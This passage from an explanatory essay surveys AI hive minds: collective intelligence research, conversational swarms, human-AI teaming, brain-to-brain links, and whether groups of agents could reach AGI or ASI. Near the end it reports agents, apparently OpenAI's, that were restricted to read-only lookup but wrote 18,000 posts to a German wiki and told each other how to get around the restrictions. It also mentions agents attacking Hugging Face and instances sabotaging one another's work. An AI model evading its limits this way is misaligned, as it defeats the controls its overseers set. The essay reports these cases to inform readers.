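The economist Phil Trammell makes a more general argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. He points out that doubling the number of identical factories doubles the output of robots, but a duplicate research team would only repeat the original team's discoveries. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, avoid repetition and combine their results. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible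 "parallelization technology". One example is a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. Without it, they would have to try one change after another, and a thousand more engineers would not help much.

After AI automates research, the pace of progress depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly still, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell does not claim to know which will happen, but he argues that forecasters have left the question out. He is right that they cannot answer it from past growth rates, because no research field has ever gained a million workers in a year.

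Those who expect more from groups have three main reasons:

- **Diversity.** Trammell accepts that today's instances are much too alike. A hundred Einsteins, he suggests, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can train instances in different ways far more easily than anyone can reshape a human brain, so AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.
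- **Specialisation.** Anthropic's security team developed its own specialists without instructions to do so, and the company expects such teams to overtake large numbers of separate agents.
- **Better coordination.** Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate instead of relying on clever instructions. The improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Mythos 5's results on hidden profiles, suggest that teamwork can improve quickly from one model to the next.

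The case for coordination has the best evidence so far, while the case for diversity is mostly a forecast. Diversity also conflicts with one of the main advantages of copies, which is that their weights can be averaged. This may no longer work if the instances are very different.

A broader argument for groups is that a society of AI agents should surpass its members, because people together have built things that no individual could. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, replies that collective stupidity is just as real as collective intelligence. Crowds of people have produced financial bubbles as well as encyclopaedias, and the 2.4 million requests sent to a system that could accept 117 also came from a group of agents.

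Trammell proposes an experiment that would settle much of this. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. They would then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether extra agents stopped helping at a different group size.

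## Joining people and AI systems

A hive mind could include people as well as AI systems. AI could coordinate a discussion among thousands of people, a worldwide network of people and machines could work as a global brain, or electrodes could link people's brains to computers and to each other. Researchers have run many experiments on people who work with AI but very few on linked brains, and the global brain is still mostly a theory.

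### The collective intelligence factor

Psychologists use the term general intelligence for what a person's results on different mental tests have in common. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for something similar in groups. If groups that are good at puzzles also tend to be good at negotiating, a single score can summarise a group's ability. The paper calls this score the collective intelligence factor, or *c*.

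The researchers tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Each group then played draughts against a computer. One factor explained 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next explained only 18%. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were similar, at 44% and 20%.

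The correlation between a group's *c* and its result at draughts was 0.52. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other explains, so *c* explained about 27% of the variation in draughts results. The members' average intelligence explained about 3%, which could easily be chance.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
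| Intelligence of the cleverest member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average skill at reading emotions from people's eyes | 0.26 |
| How unequally members took turns to speak | −0.41 |

Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had a lower *c*. *c* tended to be higher in groups with a larger share of women, and women's better scores at reading emotions explained most of this link.

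Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies of the factor, *c*, with 19 separate samples. Every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors found *c*, but all the independent attempts partly or completely failed. In the eight samples that compared *c* with performance on a further task, the average correlation was 0.26, which means *c* explained only about 7% of the variation in performance.

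Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, defended the factor in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) with 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They found that how members worked together predicted *c* better than the members' individual skill did. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object in *High-performing teams* (2024) that this analysis covered only studies that used the Woolley team's own set of tests. They also cite Bates and Gupta, who concluded that members' individual IQ accounts for about 80% of the differences between groups. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own experiment, two factors fitted the results better than one, but 29 groups are too few to settle the matter.

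Hardly anyone doubts that some groups work together better than others. But researchers have not settled whether one number, *c*, can measure this for every kind of task, or whether it measures much more than the members' own intelligence. Until they do, *c* is a poor basis for ranking groups of people and AI.

### Rosenberg's swarms

Louis Rosenberg, an American engineer, tries to raise a group's intelligence by changing how its members communicate. He has a financial interest in good results because he runs Unanimous AI, whose products include the software used in his experiments. Most of his co-authors work there, and *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), a newer study on the company's Thinkscape platform, cites several of his patents.

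In the earliest version, called Swarm AI, people answered a question by pulling a marker on a shared screen towards the option they preferred. Everyone saw the marker move and could adjust their pull. A 2019 study reported that this raised a group's score on an intelligence test by 14 IQ points.

The newer version uses conversation. People talk best in groups of about four to seven, so the software divides a large group into small ones and puts an AI agent in each. The agent picks out the main points of its group's discussion and passes them to agents in other groups, which bring them up as ordinary remarks. An argument can spread this way to hundreds of people, even though each person talks to only a few others.

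Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, tested this on an intelligence test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Groups of about 35 people, in seven subgroups of five, had four minutes for each question. They got 80.5% right. Another 35 people who took the test alone averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The researchers turned the groups' score into an "effective IQ":

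$$100 + 15 \times \frac{80.5 - 45.7}{18.6} \approx 128$$

The groups' average was higher than the score of any person who took the test alone. But a simple vote would also beat the average person, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. When the researchers simulated votes using the answers of people who had worked alone, the votes scored 64.1%, an effective IQ of 115. The conversation therefore added 13 IQ points more than voting would.

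The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the AI agents. The simulated voters never spoke to each other, whereas the real groups discussed every question. Five people who talk over a puzzle may do much better than five who only vote on it, even without AI. Measuring what the agents added would have required subgroups that talked but received no messages from other subgroups.

His other results range from striking to modest. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. The 2024 paper reports that the conversational estimate had half the error of an estimate pooled from a survey of the same people, but with only one jar, luck could have had a large effect on the result. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*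 (2024), groups of 25 to 30 people picked American football players for a fantasy league over 11 weeks and outperformed 66% of the people who chose alone.

### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

A person can easily do better with AI than without it, just by copying the AI's answers. It is harder for the pair to beat whichever of the two does better alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people who work with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it. But the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The team's earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found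 a similar shortfall of 0.23.

The 2026 figure for the better of the two comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

A little algebra shows why pairs so often fall short. Suppose the AI is right with probability $q$. The person changes a share $h$ of its right answers to wrong ones, and corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers. The pair is then right with probability

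$$q(1-h) + (1-q)r$$

This is higher than $q$ only if

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If an AI is right 60% of the time, a person who reviews every answer improves accuracy only if they correct its mistakes at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil its right answers. The ratio has to exceed 9 if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. So as AI improves, it gets harder for the reviewer to add anything.

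Dividing the work avoids this problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but did not establish that the division caused the improvement. People may also need to learn when the AI is unreliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the earlier review. AI explanations were associated with better joint results when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse results when they did not.

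The most encouraging recent evidence comes from people chatting with AI models. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two models. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71% alone, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points, and the pairs also beat GPT-4o alone. Llama raised scores by about 16 points, even though it did worse alone than the average person. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

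Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people who received written advice from an AI but could not reply. Those people did worse than people without advice on every question the AI got wrong, which suggests that being able to question the AI matters. The people who gained most from the chats were better at working out what information the AI had, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

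Both chat models are old and made many mistakes that people could correct. The experiment does not show that a person would improve a leading 2026 model's answers to these kinds of questions. People may still add a great deal when they have information the AI lacks, such as what a patient said at the last appointment.

### Heylighen's global brain

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has argued since the 1990s that people and their machines are forming a global brain. In his analogy, each person or computer is a neuron, and web links and other communication channels are synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain learns partly by strengthening the connections it uses often, and Heylighen thinks the network can learn the same way, without anybody in charge.

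In 1996 he and his colleague Johan Bollen described an experiment with a small website that had one page for each of 150 common English nouns. Volunteers moved from each word to whichever of the suggested words seemed most related, and three rules changed the links:

- If someone went from "bread" to "butter", the link from "bread" to "butter" became stronger.
- The link back from "butter" to "bread" also became a little stronger.
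- If the person then went on to "knife", the site strengthened a direct link from "bread" to "knife".

The links were random at first, but the site gradually came to connect words that people associate with each other. The volunteers each contributed only a few clicks, and none of them planned the arrangement.

In later work Heylighen described how such a network could solve problems. Someone who cannot solve a problem passes it on, perhaps partly solved, and it keeps moving until it reaches a person or program that can finish it. Successful routes become stronger, so similar problems reach a solver sooner. He argued that an AI cut off from the world could not make itself vastly more intelligent, because intelligence develops through contact with real problems. He therefore expected superintelligence to come from the whole network, which would not have to feel anything, unlike Vinge's networks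 that "wake up".

In his 2015 paper *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen expected the global brain to become, for practical purposes, omniscient, omnipresent, omnipotent and benevolent to everyone. It would have the knowledge to answer almost any question, be available everywhere, and coordinate people and machines well enough to solve most practical problems. It would also reduce conflict, because cooperation wastes less than fighting.

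Much of the mechanism now exists. Search engines and social networks learn from billions of clicks, and AI models learn from what people write. The prediction about benevolence has held up much less well. A link becomes stronger when people use it, even if it leads to nothing true or useful, so a false rumour can spread as easily as news of a cure. Companies also tune their networks to sell advertising, which Heylighen's rules did not account for. Better connections help people find allies for a conflict as well as partners for trade.

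### Lanier's objection

In his 2006 essay *Digital Maoism*, the American computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier argued against treating the crowd as a mind. His Wikipedia entry kept describing him as a film director because he had made one experimental film years before, and when he corrected it, somebody changed it back. The text seemed to have no particular author, so he had no one to argue with.

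Lanier thinks crowds can be useful, and that they do best when someone else has set the question, the answer is simple, such as a price or a number, and individuals check the information the crowd relies on. Guessing the number of gumballs in a jar meets the first two conditions, but writing a constitution meets neither. An average of a thousand drafts would probably be worse than the best draft.

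Lanier also objects on moral grounds. If people believe that the network is the author, they stop asking who did the work, who deserves payment and who is responsible for mistakes. He has since extended this argument to AI. A translation program depends on examples from a huge number of human translators, and calling it a mind hides their contribution.

The objection is stronger as a warning about credit and responsibility than as a claim that no group can have abilities of its own. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. The accounting system could do something the scribe could not, even if the scribe deserves full credit for the accounts.

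Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city", through shifting combinations of people and AI agents, rather than as a "single meta-mind". They want institutions in which some AI systems check others, much as courts check governments. Their comparison to a city describes the present network better than Heylighen's idea of a global brain does. People and machines online share a great deal of information, but they pursue many different goals, and no process determines what the whole network will do.

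### BrainNet

A direct link between brains would be much closer than a website. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, connected three people at a time so that they could play a simple game like Tetris together. A block fell towards a line with a gap in it, and the players had to decide whether to turn the block so that it would fit. Two players, the Senders, could see the gap. The third, the Receiver, controlled the block but could not see the gap. They sat in separate rooms and communicated in these steps:

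1. Each Sender looked at one of two lights, which flashed 17 times a second for "rotate" and 15 times a second for "do not rotate".
2. Electrodes on the Sender's scalp picked up brain activity at the same frequency, and a computer worked out which light it was.
3. A magnetic coil on the Receiver's head sent one pulse for each Sender. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash of light, which meant "rotate". A weak one produced no flash.
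4. The Receiver weighed the two answers and chose by looking at one of two flashing lights.
5. The Senders saw the result and could send a correction in a second round.

Five groups each played 16 games and got an average of 13 right (81.25%), where guessing would give 50%. To make one Sender in each group unreliable, the researchers sent the wrong answer from that Sender in 10 of the 16 games. The Receivers gradually learned to rely on the other Sender.

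Each Sender sent one bit per round, so a game with two Senders and two rounds carried at most 4 bits. Because of errors, much less got through. Jiang and colleagues measured this with mutual information, which is how much one person's decision reveals about another's:

$$I(R;S) = \sum_{r,s} p(r,s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(r,s)}{p(r)\,p(s)}$$

Here $r$ is the Receiver's decision, $s$ is the Sender's decision, $p(r,s)$ is their joint probability, and $p(r)$ and $p(s)$ are their separate probabilities. The result is 0 bits if the decisions are unrelated and 1 bit if each can be perfectly predicted from the other. It was 0.051 bits for the unreliable Sender and 0.336 bits for the reliable Sender, about the value expected if the Receiver agreed with the reliable Sender 83% of the time.

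Adding the two Senders gives a rough total for the 32 rounds of a session:

$$(0.336 + 0.051) \times 32 \approx 12.4 \text{ bits}$$

A computer normally uses 8 bits to store one letter, so a whole session carried about a letter and a half of information. This may be too high, because small samples inflate mutual information. The researchers estimated this inflation at about 0.045 bits, which is almost the entire figure for the unreliable Sender.

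The link was also slow. The computer needed 10 seconds to read the Senders' choices, safety rules required 8 seconds between pulses, and the Receiver's choice took another 10 seconds. Each round therefore took 28 seconds, and the link carried about 0.014 bits per second. Speech, at 39 bits per second, is nearly 3,000 times as fast.

BrainNet was a technical achievement, since the players communicated without speaking or pressing a button. But they used a code they had agreed in advance, and the Receiver never experienced the Sender's view of the gap. If the researchers had told everyone that a flash meant "do not rotate", the same flash would have carried the opposite message.

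Other experiments have combined signals from several brains without sending anything back. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (2015), Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of two or three monkeys, which moved a virtual arm together without receiving each other's thoughts. In one version, one monkey controlled the horizontal movement and another the vertical. The monkeys' brain activity became more alike with practice.

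### Brain interfaces in 2026

In 2026 brain interfaces are still mainly medical devices for people who have lost an ability such as movement or speech. Implants inside the skull pick up far more information than electrodes on the scalp. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant with 256 electrodes for a man with motor neurone disease. It turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct. That is about a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation, which runs at about 150 words a minute. His rate corresponds to roughly 8 bits per second, hundreds of times faster than BrainNet.

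AI is already part of this link. The system identifies likely speech sounds from the man's brain activity, and a language model predicts the most probable words. Each sentence is therefore partly a computer prediction, which the man can accept or reject.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes, and its first users have moved cursors and played computer games by imagining movements. Putting information into the brain is much harder than reading it out. Cochlear implants, the most successful similar devices, use only about 20 electrodes to help deaf people understand speech, but they stimulate the nerve from the ear rather than the brain. A person with a speech implant can send a friend a sentence, but the friend still has to read it.

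### Whether close links could merge minds

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, argue that with enough connections, two people would stop exchanging messages and become one mind. Their argument starts with the two halves of an ordinary brain:

1. A bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connects the halves, and a person normally has one stream of conscious thought.
2. When surgeons cut the bundle, usually to treat epilepsy, each half seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention.
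3. The connections are therefore what makes the two halves one mind.
4. If engineers joined two people's brains with a similar number of connections, the reverse should happen, and two minds should become one.

They think this would take at least millions of connections. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, and the natural bundle has about 200,000 times as many connections.

Sotala and Valpola prefer a less direct route, through an artificial extension of the brain that they call an exocortex. They think a brain could adopt one mainly because its outer layer, the cortex, is very adaptable. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area learned to process images. Adults who receive pictures as patterns of touch on the tongue can come to experience them as a kind of sight. After a person's brain had grown together with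 an exocortex, which might take months or years, the exocortex could connect to other people's exocortices.

They give an example of what sharing thoughts would add. An economist and a physicist might each know half of an important connection between their fields. In conversation, the economist can ask only about things he already suspects are relevant. If their minds merged, the physicist's knowledge would come to the economist's mind whenever it was useful, as his own memories do.

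People share thoughts, rather than exchange signals, if what one knows can affect the other's reasoning without first becoming a message that the other has to notice and interpret. BrainNet clearly fails this test, and so does a speech implant. A faster link might fail it too, because the extra signals are only noise to a brain that has not learned what they mean. Each brain stores its memories in its own way, so an adult's cortex could not simply read another's, much as most language models need a converter to use each other's caches. Sotala and Valpola accept this, and say that the two sides would have to learn the associations through experience.

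Split-brain cases also give weaker support than they seem to for the idea that joining brains would merge minds. In 2017 the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two people after surgeons had cut the bundle of fibres connecting the halves of their brains. Both could report objects anywhere in their field of view, with speech or either hand, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had split perception but not consciousness. Some people are born without these fibres and still seem to have a single mind. The two halves of a brain also share a body, a brainstem and a lifetime of experience, which may help to keep the mind unified.

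Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are probably the closest natural case. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels, and that they can communicate without speaking. Yet they have different tastes and personalities, and they argue. The evidence comes largely from family and journalists, but it suggests that two people can share experiences through a lifelong physical link and remain separate people.

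Even a successful merger could have a serious drawback. Sotala and Valpola expect two directly connected brains to have only one focus of attention, so the pair could no longer do two unrelated things at once. An exocortex might avoid this by running several streams of thought that share a memory, but nobody has built one. People might also have good reasons to refuse a merger. A doctor who merged with a friend would reveal her patients' secrets, and two people might discover that they don't share the goal they thought they did. In one of Sotala and Valpola's examples, two minds merge to promote communism, study it together, and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

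## Where a hive mind would fall in the sequence

Writers who fit a hive mind into the development of AI place it after superintelligence, as one form of superintelligence, on the route from AGI to ASI, or before any single system reaches AGI. The order matters for safety. If groups become very capable before their members do, a developer who tests only the members will miss what the group can do.

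### After superintelligence

Speculative accounts of the far future tend to place the merging of minds last. Hall's hyperhuman AI, for instance, combines a thousand AIs, each already above the human range. Genewein and colleagues present their Borg-like collective as one form that a society of superintelligences might take. They also cite a scenario by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in which digital minds live in a simulated world and seek ever more computing power to enlarge it. Death might hardly matter to these minds, because a perfect backup could take over. As their world sped up, they might notice only that the physical world seemed to slow down.

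The best argument for this order is that a hive mind would depend on exact copying and fast sharing of experience, and both get easier as computers improve. A superintelligence might also solve problems that human engineers have failed to solve, such as merging copies that have specialised for months.

But a hive mind doesn't require any of this. Developers already average gradients across copies of ordinary models, and an ant colony acts as a unit although no single ant is clever. A hive mind of superintelligences might also be just a larger ASI, because the DeepMind definition allows one ASI to consist of millions of instances.

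### As a form of superintelligence

Bostrom counts collective superintelligence, in which many minds work as a group, as one of three forms of superintelligence. A group can qualify because definitions of ASI concern what a system can do, so how it is organised should not change its stage. For example, a city that needs a bridge would get the same design from one vast mind as from a million linked ones.

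However, Bostrom's category differs from the hive mind because his definition requires many intellects that together perform extremely well, but doesn't require them to act as one.

| | Acts as one | Does not act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent | A million linked AI experts with a single plan | A market of AI companies that together outperform any human organisation |
| Not superintelligent | An ant colony | The world coffee market |

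A hive mind can therefore be superintelligent or fairly unintelligent, and a collective superintelligence need not have a common purpose.

*Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the question of whether AI moves beyond AGI towards ASI once groups have abilities that no member has. By Bostrom's definition, those abilities would have to cover a very wide range of subjects. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did something no mathematician had managed, but this doesn't show that they could run a hospital or negotiate a treaty.

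Treating the hive mind as a form of superintelligence is the tidiest of the four positions, and it is hard to fault as a definition. But it leaves open when such a group might appear and whether it would appear before a single mind of similar ability.

### As a route from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AGI might lead to superintelligence (ASI): more computing power, models and data; new kinds of algorithm; groups of agents; and recursive self-improvement. Progress on one route can help the others.

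The multi-agent route starts with agents that are each about as capable as a person. The group divides a large problem into parts and gives each part to the agent with the most suitable skills or tools, so no agent has to hold the whole problem in its context. A group organised tightly enough could become a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, such as a fully automated company with goals of its own. Alternatively, the agents could trade with one another, and prices and auctions would determine which agent does what. Genewein and colleagues expect both arrangements to exist and want to know which suits which situation.

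Their strongest reason for taking this route seriously is that it could work even if individual models stopped improving at human level. They estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold each year. If a group of AGI agents cost $1 billion to run today and the trend lasted ten years, the cost would fall to

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^{10}} \approx \$954$$

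At that price, a small business could afford the group, and a government could run a million such groups. The trend may not last ten years, but after six years the group would cost only about $244,000.

Even if agents are cheap to run, they have to be able to combine their work. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on the science known before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that a large group might become superintelligent even if the barrier held each member at human level, but if no member can form a new concept, it isn't clear how a million of them would. Human societies got past Newton partly by running experiments, so a group that could run its own might succeed, though the experiments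 would limit its speed.

A group also doesn't become an agent just by performing well. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, List describes a study where the political scientist Nicholas Miller invented an "aggregate student" for multiple-choice exams. For each question, this student gave the class's most common answer. It did much better on average than the real students, because their mistakes were scattered over several wrong answers. Yet nobody would say that the class had a mind. A group of AGI agents could become superintelligent in the same way without becoming a hive mind.

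### Cooperative self-improvement

Groups may also be able to improve themselves. Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three kinds, which they compare with human evolution:

- "Genetic" improvement changes the design of AI systems, including their code and chips.
- "Memetic" improvement adds to the stock of useful material, such as proofs, notes and software tools, much as human culture does.
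- "Cooperative" improvement comes from dividing work among specialists.

Cooperative improvement is a cycle. Specialists do each job with less computing power, and the group uses the surplus to run more agents. A larger group has room for specialities that were not worthwhile before, and these save more computing power. As a human example, Genewein and colleagues say that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even with every textbook he needed.

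The cycle's total effect depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose specialisation lets a group do 10% more work with the same resources. If every round brings another 10%, the group does 2.6 times as much work after ten rounds. If each round brings half the gain of the one before, the group never does more than about 21% more work than it did at the start.

There is little evidence yet that the cycle has started. Few of today's agents are real specialists, and Genewein and colleagues think that groups often gain just from doing many things at once. They leave open how much cooperative improvement will matter. The multi-agent route is plausible, and the Navier–Stokes proof shows that very large groups can do useful work. But nobody has shown that a group can keep raising its own ability in this way.

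### Before any single general mind

Some researchers think that groups of AI agents could reach AGI before any single agent does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the patchwork hypothesis. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and argue that a network of agents might meet this definition even if no single agent in it did.

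They illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A receives the request and has Agent B find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit from the filings. Agent D writes and runs a program to analyse the trends, and Agent A summarises the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. If a network could do the same for nearly every kind of task, it would have general intelligence even though none of its members did.

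The economic argument for the patchwork is that the best general model costs too much for most jobs. A shop that only needs to sort invoices will buy a cheap model that does this well enough. Buyers with different needs would create a market for many kinds of specialist model, and other companies would build software that sends each job to the right one. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI in this form a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* places the idea in a much older debate about why markets outperform central planners.

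How fast a patchwork could form depends on whether agents have common standards for finding and instructing each other, and on how cheaply companies can connect them. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if it suddenly becomes easy, general ability could emerge before anyone has built the safeguards. A better program for assigning tasks might suddenly have the same effect, even if no agent in the network had changed.

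It would be hard to tell when a network of agents had become a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. The network could also include people. It would count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if people did only narrow jobs, such as repairing a machine, while the AI agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

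In *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, Gharbawi makes the related and fair criticism that most discussions of AGI assume a single system. But the case for a patchwork has weakened since 2025, because it depends on individual agents having large gaps that others can fill. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and one of them could do all four jobs in the financial example alone. Cheap specialists may still do most of the world's routine work to save money, but AGI would not depend on them.

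A patchwork of agents might also not be a hive mind. It could act as a unit if one agent were in charge, but competing agents in a market would share little more than information.

### The argument from evolution

Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of life. They think the usual picture of the singularity, in which one enormous mind improves itself, is "almost certainly wrong". Their argument has three steps:

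1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social group, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could.
2. AI continues this series. Language models learn from the record of human communication, and they reason by a kind of internal conversation.
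3. The next leap will therefore also come from societies, this time of people and AI agents.

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) extend the series back to the first many-celled organisms and suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose abilities exceed those of any one model. In a passage quoted by Neely (2026) in *Agent networks*, they write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because its models, tools and stored memories come together only temporarily. They expect much of a network's intelligence to lie in its rules and procedures.

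The first step is only partly true. For the claim about primates, Evans and colleagues cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's theory, which links larger groups to larger brains. Social life may have driven the change, but individual brains also improved.

The evidence for the second step also complicates it, because it shows that a single system can have the benefits of a society without other agents. Evans and colleagues report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate as they work through a problem, questioning and correcting their reasoning from different points of view. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate, and it also appeared unprompted when developers rewarded models only for correct answers. This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but the debate takes place inside one model.

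The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky went further in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which Ananthaswamy recounts as holding that every mind consists of many small processes that don't themselves need to think. If that is right, a "society" comes before any individual mind, including a human one. The claim that AGI will arrive as a society is then true by definition and doesn't predict anything about separate agents.

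The third step assumes that AI faces the same constraints animals did. Human brains evolve so slowly that culture and cooperation were much quicker ways for people to become more capable. Developers, by contrast, can redesign a model within months. Genewein and colleagues point out that changes to individual models could therefore matter far more for AI than changes to individual brains have mattered for humans since our species appeared.

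### Cells, markets and the freedom to leave

The comparison with many-celled life has another problem. Almost all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes. A liver cell can't leave to join another body. Its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so evolution favours cells that do their job. Cancer develops when a line of cells multiplies at the body's expense.

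Agents in a market may run on different models and belong to owners with opposing interests, and an agent that books hotels for one company today can work for its rival tomorrow. Such a market resembles a forest more than a body, because its members depend on one another but the whole has no goals.

Copies of one model are a closer match, since their weights are roughly analogous to genes. But having the same weights does not give them a common interest. A cell that helps the body helps copies of its own genes survive, whereas an instance gains nothing from another's success unless developers have trained it to value the group's success. The three instances that sabotaged each other's translations, for example, had identical weights.

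Shared genes are not always necessary, however. *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026) describes how complex cells arose about two billion years ago, when a simple cell formed a permanent partnership with an unrelated bacterium. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. They have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. This suggests that losing independence matters more than being related. AI agents would undergo a comparable change if they became unable to work outside one group, perhaps because the group held all their memory and tools.

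Biologists still don't know in what order complex cells acquired their features. Rao stresses that there were several innovations and no single sharp threshold. So even if AI follows the biological pattern, that pattern offers no clear point at which a new stage would begin.

Evans and colleagues also describe an arrangement that resembles a body much more than a market does. An agent with a difficult problem copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck can create its own group, and the groups disappear once they have solved the problem. All the copies come from one agent and work only for it. But this works best if the original agent is already good at many things, so the single general mind would come before the group.

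The evidence from 2026 also favours that order. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. Five communicating agents using an older model solved 8% of it. The two results may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is large, and a better model explains it more easily than better teamwork does.

Astra's score rose to 99.9% when the testers used software that preserved its reasoning between requests. This supports Bratton and colleagues' view that the structure around a model matters a great deal. But the system is still one model with a better memory, and few people would call that a society.

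### A forecast of AI superorganisms

In April 2025, a writer on an internet forum predicted that groups of agents would take the leading role before individual agents could outperform people. The forecast gave dates, so it can be used to test the fourth position. The writer used "AI superorganism" to mean a group of perhaps millions of agents that changes its own structure with little human supervision.

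| Phase and predicted dates | Prediction | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corporations, April to July 2025 | People arrange agents into teams with managers and supervise them closely | Broadly correct, since developers were using such teams by the end of 2025 |
| 2. "Algae", August 2025 to early 2026 | Superorganisms appear, spread quickly and replace the supervised teams | Partly correct and late, with self-organised groups in June and July 2026 |
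| 3. "Sharks", early 2026 to early 2027 | Superorganisms from different companies trade with and attack each other | Agents attacked an outside company, but the known groups each came from one developer |
| 4. AI overtakes humanity, from early 2027 | AI has more influence on the future than people do | Not yet due |

The forecast was right that agents would organise themselves without instructions. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) reports a case from mid-June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed to look things up online without writing anything. They found a way to write to an obscure German wiki and left 18,000 posts there. They asked each other for answers, pooled their results and explained how to get around the restrictions.

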